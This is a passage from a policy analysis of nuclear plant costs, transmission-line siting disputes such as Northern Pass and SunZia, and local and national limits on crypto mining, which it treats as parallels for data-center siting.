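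Utilities also chose larger reactors, expecting them to be cheaper per kilowatt. Other things being equal, a reactor 25% larger cost 12% less per kilowatt. But larger reactors took longer to build, and the cost of the extra time more than cancelled the saving.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided the cost of one common reactor type into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. The rest came from the steel, concrete, equipment and labor that went directly into the plant.

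Pielke treats the 72% as mostly a cost of regulation, since engineers and supervisors had to meet changing requirements. Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious, citing a government database that lists new safety rules as a cause, but also rework, inadequate engineering before construction and low morale. The 72% includes the cost of redrawing a pipe whether the rules changed or the first drawing was wrong, so it can't show how much of the cost came from regulation.

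The MIT researchers looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. They did not rule out regulation as a cause of some of the other 70%, because designers had often changed the building for several reasons at once, including safety. The containment building's direct cost is only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so the 30% figure may not apply to the rest of the plant.

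Their evidence on labor is less favorable to the builders. Workers interviewed at six plants were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, overcrowded work areas and crews scheduled to work in the same place. Over the study period, productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally. New safety rules could have caused some of these problems, but tool shortages usually have nothing to do with radiation.

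Evidence from other countries is also ambiguous. Pielke points out that South Korea's construction costs fell by about half between its first reactor, begun in 1972, and two begun in 1997. He concludes that American costs rose because of policy choices. But South Korea also had steadier rules and a single state-owned utility that built the same design repeatedly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. A standard design alone may not have been enough to lower costs in the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within all four of the most common American designs, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of them. The Breakthrough Institute also thinks the lack of standardization explains less than people suppose.

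Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion. According to a Department of Energy report that Pielke cites, the overruns came from components that failed tests, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and inexperienced workers. Most of these are management failures, though the components were tested against nuclear quality standards.

Safety regulation is still probably the main cause of added cost from the 1970s on. Costs rose as the rules multiplied, and the mechanism is clear. But well-managed builders coped with the same rules much better, so some of the cost that supporters of nuclear power attribute to regulation came from handling it badly. Some comparisons also start from a misleadingly low baseline. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that General Electric and Westinghouse may have lost about $1 billion on 13 early plants they sold at fixed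 prices, so reactors had never been as cheap as those prices suggested.

### Calvert Cliffs and the time lost

Opponents of individual plants seldom won outright. Montgomery and Quirk knew of no case in which a federal licensing board had refused a licence because of opposition. Opponents did slow the process, but so did a shortage of regulators. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, and the Atomic Energy Commission's staff couldn't keep up. Between applications made in 1966 and those made in 1970, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 14 months to 41 in contested cases and from 9 months to 28 even where nobody objected. These averages cover small numbers of plants.

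A trade magazine's 1970 survey also found many causes of delay. Labor trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25, late delivery of reactor vessels 21 and public opposition 16.

Opponents had more effect when they changed the rules for every plant. The best example is the Calvert Cliffs case, which a citizens' group brought over one plant on Chesapeake Bay. The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules under the act let its licensing boards ignore most effects other than radiation unless someone raised them. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission itself had to weigh the full environmental effects of each reactor and the alternatives to building it.

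The commission applied the ruling to every plant that wasn't yet operating. By October 1972, construction had been delayed at 48 plants, according to a contemporary estimate in Montgomery and Quirk. The Breakthrough Institute calculates that reactors finished under the new requirements took over two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25% more. Some of that increase came from other rules of the same period, such as those on emergency cooling.

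The first Calvert Cliffs reactor began operating in 1975 despite the group's opposition. Its estimated cost had risen from $156 per kilowatt in 1968 to $414. The group did, however, delay dozens of projects elsewhere. Montgomery and Quirk considered this typical, writing that the main success of such groups was "generic rather than specific to individual plants".

In the years just after 1971, environmental review and safety rules together were the main cause of delays to nuclear plants. From 1974, utilities caused much of the delay. That year they delayed 36% of all nuclear units under construction, mostly on purpose, because they were short of money or no longer needed the power so soon. No single cause was clearly the largest over the whole period.

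### Shoreham

At the Shoreham plant on Long Island, a local refusal and a federal safety rule together stopped a reactor that neither would have stopped alone.

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in the mid-1960s and first expected it to cost about $75 million. It soon chose a larger reactor. Its estimate rose from $159 per kilowatt in January 1968 to $377 in January 1973, according to figures that Montgomery and Quirk collected. The company still didn't have a construction permit, which a residents' group was contesting. It received the permit later that year and finished the plant in 1984. The plant eventually cost more than $5 billion.

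Suffolk County, where the plant stood, had no power to judge whether the reactor was safe, because federal law reserves that question for the NRC. But after Three Mile Island, the NRC had begun to require state and local emergency evacuation plans before it would license a reactor, according to the Energy Information Administration. The county would normally supply the police, buses and much of the knowledge for such a plan.

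In February 1983 the county legislature resolved, by 15 votes to 1, that the area could not be evacuated safely in a serious accident. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave by road. The county refused to adopt an evacuation plan or take part in one, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. In 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to do this.

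The NRC allowed tests at low power that year, but full operation required an acceptable plan. Delay was expensive by then, since interest at 10% on $4 billion of spending would come to $400 million a year.

In 1987 the NRC got around the refusal by changing its rules so that it could approve a utility's own plan, on the assumption that local officials would help in a real emergency whatever they had said beforehand. It granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, two months after the company had agreed with the state to close the plant. The company sold Shoreham to a state authority for one dollar, and in return the state supported rate increases that made customers pay for much of the loss.

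The county's veto worked because a safety rule required its cooperation. A coal plant would not have needed an evacuation plan, so the county's 1983 vote would have had nothing to block. The rule alone would not have stopped Shoreham, since other reactors opened under it with the help of their local governments. Because the closure depended on both the rule and the county's refusal, it makes little sense to ask what share each caused.

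The veto also had limits. Massachusetts refused in 1986 to join emergency planning for the Seabrook reactor, just over the border in New Hampshire, but the NRC licensed the plant under its new rules in 1990, and it opened. New York had other leverage over Shoreham's owner because the state's utility commission set the company's rates. In 1985 the commission had ruled that about $1.4 billion of the plant's cost resulted from imprudent management and that customers shouldn't pay it. The company therefore needed an agreement with the state more than a federal licence.

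That ruling also suggests that opponents didn't cause most of the cost. Much of the overrun came before the county's vote, and the commission blamed a large part of it on the company.

### Does local power predict cost?

Shoreham could be an exception. Benson (2019) looked for a general pattern in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*. Benson hypothesized that power plants cost more and take longer where regional governments have more independence, because opponents then have more officials who can help them. Benson expected this effect mainly in democracies and mainly for unpopular kinds of plant.

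The first test compared countries, using a database of 1,340 power plants. Benson measured regional independence with an index, from 0 to about 24, of how much authority regional governments have over their own people. In the most democratic countries, each extra point was associated with about 4% higher overnight cost for a nuclear plant and 2.5% more construction time. These estimates imply that a difference of about seven points, which is typical between countries, would raise the cost by roughly a third and the time by a fifth. In less democratic countries, regional independence had no clear effect on nuclear costs, though construction still took longer where regions were more independent.

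In the most democratic countries, coal plants and dams also cost more where regions were more independent, but oil and gas plants did not. That fits the hypothesis if people object less to gas plants. Wind and solar farms in these countries were slightly cheaper where regions were more independent, which doesn't fit the hypothesis and which Benson couldn't explain.

Benson's alternative explanation is that decentralized countries might be worse at large, complicated projects for reasons that have nothing to do with opponents. Nuclear plants, coal plants and dams are all such projects, while factories mass-produce wind turbines and solar panels.

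The second test compared plants across American states, which had different policies but the same federal safety rules. The main analysis covered 111 nuclear plants and 116 coal plants. Nuclear plants cost about 21% more, and took about 8% longer, in states whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal than average. They also cost more in states where more people said the government was spending too little on the environment. Neither state policy nor public opinion had a detectable effect on coal plants, which attracted much less opposition at the time. If liberal states were just more expensive places to do business, coal plants should have been affected too.

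This is reasonable evidence that state politics added to nuclear costs beyond the effect of federal rules. It's weaker evidence about local refusal, because Benson had no direct measure of opposition to any plant. The number of environmental groups in a state, perhaps the closest substitute, predicted nothing. Plants that opponents stopped completely are also missing from the data, since a cancelled reactor has no final cost.

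The results also don't separate local opposition from safety regulation. In one mechanism Benson proposes, politicians respond to opponents by demanding a more cautious design. In another, opponents delay a plant, which makes it more likely to face new federal requirements before it opens. California's Diablo Canyon plant began operating about a decade later than its owner had first projected, after protests over earthquakes and interventions by state agencies. Protesters and regulators each caused some of that delay, but their effects can't be measured separately.

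### Lost output

The country lost some useful electricity when reactors were cancelled, but less than their full 110,000 megawatts would have supplied. Demand was growing so slowly that utilities would have had little use for some of that capacity. But the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the cancelled plants could have saved money by replacing expensive oil and gas, even if demand never recovered.

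Local refusal directly caused very little of the lost nuclear capacity. The ten reactors that local opponents or state siting authorities helped to stop would have supplied about 10,800 megawatts, a tenth of the cancelled capacity, and Shoreham would have added about 800 megawatts. These figures overstate the effect of local opposition, because some of the state refusals were based on low demand.

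Demand and finance explain why orders stopped in the mid-1970s, but they explain less well why orders didn't resume when demand grew again. In 1982 the agency projected that new reactors opening in 1995 would have a clear cost advantage over coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states. Nuclear generation kept rising until the unfinished plants had opened, but Pielke shows that it was essentially flat from 2006 to 2025. High construction cost is the most likely explanation for the long pause, and safety regulation probably added more to that cost than any other single factor. Weak demand therefore did the most to end the boom, but safety regulation probably did more than local refusal to prevent another one.

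That ranking depends on how much of the safety regulation local opponents caused. Citizens' groups won the Calvert Cliffs case and pressed regulators to examine hazards they might have ignored. If local opponents caused much of the later regulation, their indirect effect on output could be many times that of the ten reactors. But regulators also wrote new rules because larger reactors developed problems nobody had foreseen, and because one of them, at Three Mile Island, partly melted down. They would have tightened the rules somewhat without local opposition, but the record doesn't show by how much.

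## Transmission lines: siting without a safety dispute

Nuclear plants had to satisfy both a federal safety regulator and local opponents, so it is hard to say which constrained them more. High-voltage transmission lines are a cleaner test because no national agency has to decide whether a line is safe enough to build. Builders follow engineering codes on matters such as the height of the wires, but the legal dispute is mostly about the route. If developers cancel lines or wait many years to build them, safety regulation is unlikely to be the reason.

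### Why long lines are exposed

States hold most of the power to approve routes. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026) explains that a line may need consent from every state it crosses, and sometimes from local and tribal governments too, so one state can block a line that its neighbors support. Interstate gas pipelines don't have this problem, because FERC approves their routes.

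A transmission line also delivers no power until it is complete. If a 500-mile line needs consent from 12 counties and only 11 agree, the developer has no working line, whereas a company that planned 12 data centers and lost one would still have 11. The developer could go around the twelfth county, but the detour would cross new land, whose owners and officials might also object. The developer can't move the whole line far, because one end has to be near the dam or wind farm and the other near the customers.

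Places that a transmission line crosses but doesn't serve usually gain little from it. They may get construction jobs and some tax revenue, but they also get towers that stand for decades. FERC requires the customers who benefit from a line to pay for it, roughly in proportion to the benefit. This spares these places from paying for the line but doesn't give them a reason to want it.

### Northern Pass and its replacement

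The utility Eversource proposed Northern Pass, a 192-mile line to carry about 1,100 megawatts of Canadian hydropower through New Hampshire. On January 25, 2018, Massachusetts selected the project to supply it with electricity, according to Mintz's *Administration Gives Northern Pass a Second Chance for Energy Procurement* (2018). A week later, New Hampshire's Site Evaluation Committee, which must approve major energy projects in the state, unanimously rejected it.

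WBUR's *N.H. Site Evaluation Committee Votes Against Eversource's Northern Pass Project* (2018) reports that the committee refused the project because Eversource had not shown that the line would leave the "orderly development of the region" unharmed. Members had already discussed the project's financial and technical soundness, and money was not the objection. The state's supreme court unanimously upheld the refusal in July 2019, and Eversource gave up within a week. *Eversource gives up on Northern Pass hydropower project* (Brooks, 2019) reports that the company had spent more than $318 million over a decade and wrote off about $200 million of that. Because the line had a customer waiting, this is about as clear a case as exists of a siting decision killing a project.

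Massachusetts still wanted the hydropower. Its utilities ended talks with Eversource in March 2018 and turned to a line through Maine, the New England Clean Energy Connect. The Sierra Club (2018), an environmental group, criticized the new line as more of the same. This large-scale relocation was possible only because Maine also borders Quebec. A line from a remote wind farm might have no alternative route.

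Opponents in Maine had a different way to block the line, a statewide referendum. Construction began in January 2021, and that November 59% of voters voted to stop it. Governor Janet Mills supported the line but asked the developer to halt work when she certified the result, and the developer did, according to S&P Global (2021).

The developer sued, and Maine's highest court ruled in 2022 that applying the referendum retroactively would violate the developer's constitutional rights if it had already done substantial construction in good faith. In April 2023 a jury found that it had, GBH (2023) reported. The timing of the vote was crucial because the developer would have had no finished work to protect if voters had acted before construction began.

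The line began commercial operation on January 16, 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New transmission line connecting Hydro-Quebec to ISO-NE begins commercial operations* (2026). It can carry 1,200 megawatts, slightly more than Northern Pass would have. The estimated cost was about $1 billion when work stopped, and the final cost was $1.65 billion. The halt probably explains only part of the increase, since construction costs rose generally in those years.

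The opposition in the referendum was only partly local. NextEra, which owns New Hampshire's Seabrook nuclear plant, helped fund it, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Imported hydropower competes with the electricity NextEra sells in the region. Many residents had their own reasons to object, including about 50 miles of new line through undeveloped woodland, and it is unknown how they would have voted without the campaign. But a rival company could not have stopped the line by spending money unless voters had the power to decide on it.

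### SunZia

The SunZia transmission line carries wind power 550 miles from central New Mexico to Arizona. The line and its 3,650-megawatt wind farm cost $11 billion and became fully operational in June 2026 after nearly two decades of permitting and construction, according to the Miami Herald's *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (2026).

New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission unanimously rejected the line's proposed location in 2018. The Durango Herald reported that the application lacked the information needed to judge the line's environmental impact on communities along the route. A hearing examiner had also found that the developers hadn't adequately researched local zoning and land-use requirements. The commission let the developers apply again with a more detailed route, according to the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico senator who supported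 the project. (His office dates the decision to 2017.) Over the next few years, Heinrich brought conservation groups into discussions about the route.

The state's refusal could have caused at most about five years of the 18-year wait, and a second federal review took up some of those. The federal Bureau of Land Management did not approve a route across its land until January 2015, about seven years after the project began. It issued a second decision in May 2023, and construction started that year.

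Federal review and local opposition also overlapped. Ranchers and environmentalists worried about rangeland and wildlife, and an early dispute concerned a nearby military installation. Later, tribes and environmental groups asked a federal court to stop work on a 50-mile stretch in Arizona, saying it would disturb ancestral villages and sacred sites. The judge refused in April 2024, ruling that the request came years too late (Industrial Info Resources, 2024).

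### What wind and solar developers report

Three well-known lines can't show how often siting stops a project. The best systematic evidence concerns wind and solar farms, which also face few national safety rules. For *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* (2024), Nilson, Hoen and Rand of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 123 people who worked for developers in the United States between April and June 2023. The respondents' 62 companies accounted for about half of the country's recent wind and solar capacity.

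Respondents said at least 30% of the siting applications their companies had submitted over the previous five years ended in cancellation. When community opposition delayed a project, the average delay was about 11 months for solar and 14 for wind. Respondents' answers about causes depended on how the researchers asked.

| Question | Leading causes, in order |
|---|---|
| Cancellations in the past five years | Local ordinances or zoning; grid connection; community opposition |
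| Delays of six months or more | Grid connection; local ordinances or zoning; community opposition |
| The respondent's most recent cancelled project | Community opposition; supply chain; grid connection |

Respondents ranked local ordinances first among the causes of cancellations in general, but not among the top three when they described a particular project. General impressions may exaggerate the effect of ordinances, or respondents may have counted a hostile ordinance as community opposition. Either way, local resistance was a leading cause but far from the only one, and respondents named more than one main cause for 58% of the recent cancellations.

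A wind farm or data center may have to wait for new transmission lines, or pay for them, before it can connect to the grid. Local resistance to those lines can therefore hold back a project even in a town that would welcome it.

The survey records what developers believe, and their beliefs may not be representative. Only 19% of those eligible gave usable answers. Nilson and colleagues sought people who worked on community engagement and project development. These people probably see more angry meetings than failed negotiations with banks. Developers also benefit if legislators think local opposition is the problem, because the remedy would be to weaken local control. Of the solar respondents, 75% thought a state authority was more likely than a local one to approve a project above 100 megawatts, and only 5% thought the opposite.

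The survey could also miss some of the effect of opposition. Among solar respondents, 61% agreed that they were unlikely to attempt a project if they expected substantial opposition. Those projects never became applications, so the 30% excludes them. The survey also doesn't show how much electricity the country lost. Developers had sold or transferred only 6% of the recently cancelled projects to another company, but they may have built similar ones elsewhere themselves. Jarvis's British study, which included refused projects, is better evidence on lost output.

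The causes of project cancellations have probably changed since 2023. In 2025 the federal government froze permits for onshore wind, and the Interior Department then issued a memorandum that amounted to a moratorium on solar projects needing its approval, according to S&P Global (2025). Developers who cancelled projects after that may have faced little local opposition.

### Federal backstop authority

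In 2005, Congress tried to stop single states from blocking important lines. It gave FERC backstop siting authority, the power to approve a line when a state has not. The Secretary of Energy first had to designate a "national interest" corridor where the grid was congested. FERC could then permit a line in that corridor if a state had "withheld approval for more than one year".

Two federal appeals courts left little of this power. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit held that a state that rejects a line has not "withheld" approval, so FERC could act if a state failed to decide but not if it refused. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit threw out the first two corridors because the Department of Energy had not consulted the states adequately, and no secretary has designated one since.

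Congress revived the authority in the 2021 infrastructure law, which lets FERC consider a line even after a state has refused it, though FERC doesn't have to approve the line. FERC wrote new rules in May 2024 but declined to let its process run at the same time as a state's, as Tiernan and Boshart (2024) reported. The Department of Energy proposed ten corridors that month and narrowed the list to three in December.

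In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy also dropped three proposed transmission corridors. Its *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026) says the previous administration's policy disregarded local communities. The department prefers to finance work on existing lines, for example through a loan guarantee for rebuilding nearly 5,000 miles of them across five states. Rebuilding along an existing route avoids many siting disputes, but it doesn't connect places that have no line.

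Many state regulators would rather keep FERC out of siting decisions. In testimony to Congress, former FERC chairman Mark Christie (2026) argued that each proposed line depends on its own facts, that state regulators know local conditions best, and that FERC lacks the expertise and staff time to evaluate hundreds of lines. This is a reasonable case for letting states examine routes, but a weaker one for giving a single state the final decision on a line that mostly benefits other states, because that state's regulators have little reason to count those benefits.

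Congress tried again with a bipartisan bill to abolish the corridors and let FERC permit lines in the public interest (DiGangi, 2026, *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*). Senators amended it in November, partly to address concerns about FERC's authority, and President Trump signed it on December 3 (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Even environmental groups that fought the law called its transmission reforms vital (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). The law is too new to have produced a line, and FERC has never used its backstop authority to overrule a state in the 21 years since Congress created it.

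### Cancellations, time, cost and output

| Measure | Northern Pass | New England Clean Energy Connect | SunZia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Yes | No | No |
| Time lost | Replacement opened almost eight years after the refusal | About 17 months from the halt to the verdict | At most about five of 18 years from the state's refusal |
| Cost added | About $200 million written off | Part of a $650 million increase | Unknown |
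| Output | 1,100 megawatts lost until the Maine line opened | 1,200 megawatts delayed | 3,650 megawatts delayed |

Siting disputes led to the cancellation of one of the three lines and delayed the other two, while safety regulation played almost no part. The delays alone were expensive, because a 1,200-megawatt line can carry up to about 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year.

The effect on the whole industry's output is less certain. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers have built few lines between the country's planning regions since 2011. A 2024 study by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that another 35 gigawatts of transfer capacity between regions would help prevent shortages. But it found no need for more capacity in 13 of the 23 regions it studied, and it did not compare the cost of new lines with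 the cost of alternatives such as more power plants.

The capacity is also missing for reasons other than siting. Regions plan largely for themselves and disagree about who should pay for lines that serve several of them, so some lines probably fail before any state considers a route. Fourteen of the 35 gigawatts would connect Texas with its neighbors, and Texas has long kept its grid mostly separate to avoid federal regulation. Local and state refusals have clearly stopped some long lines and delayed others by years, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more transmission the country would have without those refusals.

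## Crypto mining: local limits, national bans and relocation

A cryptocurrency mine, unlike a transmission line, can operate almost anywhere with cheap power. Miners have also faced local limits and a national ban within a few years, so mining is the closest historical parallel to data centers.

### How mining works and why mines move

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies rely on a method called proof of work, in which miners around the world use computers to make random guesses at the answer to a numerical puzzle. The first miner to find an answer adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earns new coins. Each guess uses a tiny amount of electricity, but by early 2022 miners were making about 250 billion billion guesses a second. Bitcoin's software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks so that someone wins roughly every ten minutes, however many machines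 take part. When the price of bitcoin rises, miners add machines, and together they use more electricity to produce the same number of coins.

Mining computers are easy to move. The *Cryptocurrency Staff Report*, written in late 2018 by Chelan County PUD, a public utility in Washington State, describes one as a self-contained unit about the size of a shoebox. One common model used 1.35 kilowatts, about as much as a space heater. A thousand of them work as well in 100 homes as in one warehouse. Chinese miners used to move their machines every year to follow cheap hydropower. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6% (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

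AI data centers are much harder to move than crypto mines. A large one costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, whereas miners can run their machines in shipping containers. AI companies can also afford to pay more for power, because chips are a much larger part of their costs. A rate increase that drives miners away might therefore have little effect on an AI company. Shutdowns also reduce AI computing power more lastingly than they reduce bitcoin production. If half of all miners shut down, the mining puzzle gets easier and the rest soon produce as many bitcoins as before, but nothing similar makes up for the computing power lost when AI servers shut down.

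### Plattsburgh's moratorium

Plattsburgh, a city of about 20,000 people in northern New York, buys cheap hydropower under a contract from the 1950s and could sell it to industry for 1.9 cents a kilowatt-hour. Crypto miners began to arrive in large numbers in 2017. In the cold winter that followed, miners and electric heating together used more than the contract's fixed allotment, so the city had to buy extra power at market prices, and all its customers shared the cost.

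Some Plattsburgh residents complained of electricity bills hundreds of dollars higher than they expected, according to CoinDesk's *After Short-Lived Ban, City in Upstate NY Is Still Reckoning With Crypto* (2022). But Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh ends crypto-mining ban* (2019) reports that residential bills rose by a little over 6% that January, so cold weather probably explains most of the largest increases.

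In March 2018 the city council stopped new commercial mines from opening and existing ones from expanding for up to 18 months. Davies (2018) reported in *Bitcoin Mining Was Just Banned in a Small Town* that the council wanted to protect natural resources, residents' health and the city's "character and direction". The council voted 5 to 1 to lift the moratorium after 11 months. By then the state's utility commission had approved a tariff, known as Rider A, that charged miners for the extra power the city had to buy, and the city had adopted its own rules on matters such as fire safety and heat.

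The moratorium didn't force out any existing mine. WAMC's *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium* reports that two mining companies kept operating under it but could not expand. The larger one, Coinmint, later moved most of its computing to Massena, another town in northern New York. CoinDesk links the move to rising electricity costs and to the new tariff, which required a million-dollar deposit that Coinmint sued to avoid. Coinmint (2019) blamed Plattsburgh's winter prices, saying it had paid 5.4 cents a kilowatt-hour in February 2019, when the wholesale price was 2.1 cents. The company had leased the Massena site in 2017 and announced the move eight months after the moratorium ended. Both accounts suggest that the cost of power drove the move more than the moratorium did.

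Plattsburgh had little reason to try to keep Coinmint. The company employed fewer than ten people there, according to a former mayor, while a plastics manufacturer employed about 450 and used about half as much power. Coinmint still kept a 10-megawatt mine in the city, compared with a reported 80 megawatts in Massena.

Massena then adopted its own moratorium, which lasted several years. Officials replaced it with regulations in 2024, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2024). Around the same time, three of Coinmint's customers decided to vacate 110 megawatts of capacity at the site, so the friendlier policy did not guarantee that miners would stay.

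Massena and Plattsburgh are now both arguing about data centers. In September 2026, Massena's town board voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium that would have restricted a proposed 635-megawatt data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). The developer already runs a Bitcoin mine there, in a former aluminum plant. The following month, Plattsburgh's council scheduled a vote on a new pause covering "certain high energy use facilities", according to Bradley's *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”* (2026).

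### Chelan County's electricity rates

Chelan County, in central Washington, has some of the country's cheapest hydropower. Its utility serves about 50,000 customers, who used an average of about 200 megawatts in 2018. The utility paused large new connections in December 2014, after the price of bitcoin rose, and then adopted a higher rate for customers who use a lot of power in a small space. Developers opened new mines across the Columbia River in Douglas and Grant counties instead, according to Northwest News Network's *Chelan County Utility Hikes Rates To Check Cryptocurrency Server Farms* (2016).

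A larger rush of miners came when bitcoin's price rose again in late 2017. Within a few months they had applied for more than 200 megawatts, which would have doubled the utility's load. Staff worried that the utility would spend heavily on equipment and power for customers who might leave as soon as the price fell. They also found unauthorized mines in apartments, where overloaded wiring could start fires. In March 2018 the utility's board stopped accepting applications for new or larger mines.

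The moratorium on new applications lasted about a year. In December 2018 the board approved a special rate for miners starting April 1, 2019, according to Lake Chelan Now's *Moratorium on new requests to end the same day*. Miners in commercial and industrial areas would pay a little over 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, about twice the usual rate. A one-megawatt mine running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so its annual bill would rise from roughly $260,000 to $530,000. The local radio station KPQ reports that delays pushed the start to 2022, so some miners may have had several years to adjust.

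Malachi Salcido, Chelan County's main miner, said his power bills had risen by 75–80%, turning a small profit into a large loss. In response, he replaced his mining machines there with servers for AI and other data processing, and kept mining in Douglas and Grant counties, according to KPQ's *Wenatchee Valley Bitcoin Miner Says Chelan PUD Bill Up 80%*. The utility later put data centers in the same rate class as miners. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Changes Rates For Bitcoin Miners and Data Centers* reports that the whole class was then using only 9 megawatts.

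Nobody seems to have tracked where the other applicants went, and many may have given up. Bitcoin fell from almost $20,000 in December 2017 to less than $5,000 in November 2018, so much of the 200 megawatts would never have been built even without a moratorium. But mining in the county stayed small even after the price rose far above its 2017 peak, so the special rate probably had a lasting effect.

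Grant County's experience supports this. It had its own surge of applications and adopted a new rate, phased in from April 2019, that Northwest News Network expected to roughly triple miners' bills. Miners' demand averaged 12.9 megawatts over the year to August 2020 but only 3.9 megawatts from April 2020 onwards (Schweizer 2021, *Cryptocurrency rates subject of Grant PUD commission discussion*). Bitcoin's scheduled halving of miners' rewards in May 2020 may have caused some of that fall. But by January 2021, bitcoin's price was near a record and miners' demand in the county had risen only slightly.

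Grant County's rule worked so well that miners no longer used enough power to qualify for the special class, so the utility planned to move them to ordinary rates. That may be why Salcido could later say that miners there didn't pay extra.

### New York's pause and the Greenidge dispute

In November 2022 New York became the first state to pause new and renewed air permits for fossil-fuelled power plants that supplied proof-of-work mines on site. The pause lasted two years, though legislators had earlier considered three. The law also required the state's environmental agency to study how mining affected New York's climate goals, Fortune (2022) reported. The agency still hadn't finished the study a month before the pause expired, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month*.

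The law applied to few mines. Miners who bought power from the grid could still open and expand, and plants with valid permits could keep running. It is unknown how many companies dropped plans for a gas-fired mine in New York or built one in another state.

Greenidge Generation, whose mine had done most to provoke the law, was exempt because it had already applied to renew its permit. It mined bitcoin at its own gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake, where residents worried about warm water and algal blooms as well as emissions. The state's environmental agency refused to renew the air permit in June 2022, saying the plant's emissions conflicted with New York's 2019 climate law. Greenidge appealed and kept mining. In November 2024 a state judge annulled the refusal and sent the case back to the agency, and a year later they settled on a new permit with lower emissions limits. Greenidge had opened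 a mine in South Carolina in late 2021, before the refusal, so the dispute can't have been the original reason for that expansion.

Neighbors of another gas-fired mine, in North Tonawanda, complained of constant noise. The city has a moratorium too, and in June 2026 extended it by a year while it studied a proposal to turn the mine into an AI data center (Kassahun, 2026, *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*).

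### Noise fights and preemption in Arkansas and Texas

Miners in Arkansas persuaded the state to limit local restrictions on them. The Arkansas Data Centers Act of 2023 barred cities and counties from imposing requirements on mines that they didn't impose on other data centers, and from rezoning land to discriminate against miners. It also protected miners from discriminatory electricity rates. The act therefore barred versions of both measures that Plattsburgh and Chelan County had used.

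The industry lost part of this protection in 2024, about a year after the law passed. Residents near a mine outside Greenbrier, north of Little Rock, had sued over the noise of its cooling fans, and people in other rural areas had similar complaints. Legislators amended the law to let local governments regulate mines again, require mines to reduce their noise and get a state permit, and bar owners with ties to China and several other countries. Worry about Chinese ownership helped the amendments pass, so it's uncertain whether noise complaints alone would have been enough. The amendments mainly affected how and where companies could operate in Arkansas, and the state did not ban mining.

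Texas counties have no general zoning power and little control over noise, so the state didn't need such a law to protect miners from county officials. Residents near Granbury, southwest of Fort Worth, complained for years about the fans at a 300-megawatt mine, and they sued its owner, MARA, in 2024. Some also proposed forming a new city, which could have set its own noise limits, but voters rejected this in November 2025. The mine stayed, though MARA built a sound wall and switched many of its machines to quieter liquid cooling.

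### China's ban

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation. Since these are not safety reasons, the ban is better evidence of a national government's power than of how well safety regulation works.

The best data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge. It estimates each country's share of the computing power used to mine bitcoin from the locations that miners report to several mining pools. Miners in a pool combine their machines and share the rewards.

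| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | About 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole shift to other countries. Its immediate effect was still very large, with worldwide mining power falling by 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) dates the low point in mining power to June 27 and its near-complete recovery to December 21 that year, and reports a new record in February 2022. The industry probably lost more than these dates suggest, because it might have kept growing in the second half of 2021 without the ban.

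Bitcoin's design encouraged the recovery. When 38% of mining power stops and the puzzle becomes easier, each remaining machine earns about 1.6 times as many coins for the same electricity. China's ban therefore gave miners in Texas and Kazakhstan a reason to buy more machines, including those that Chinese miners could no longer use at home.

Many Chinese miners didn't leave. China's reported share of mining was close to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could build so many hidden mines in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept running secretly and hidden their locations by routing their traffic through other countries. This rerouting would also explain why Germany and Ireland appeared to have large shares despite having almost no known mines.

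Many machines in China did stop in June, however. Disguising their locations would not have changed the worldwide total, which fell 38%. But some of the July and August recovery recorded in other countries may have taken place in China.

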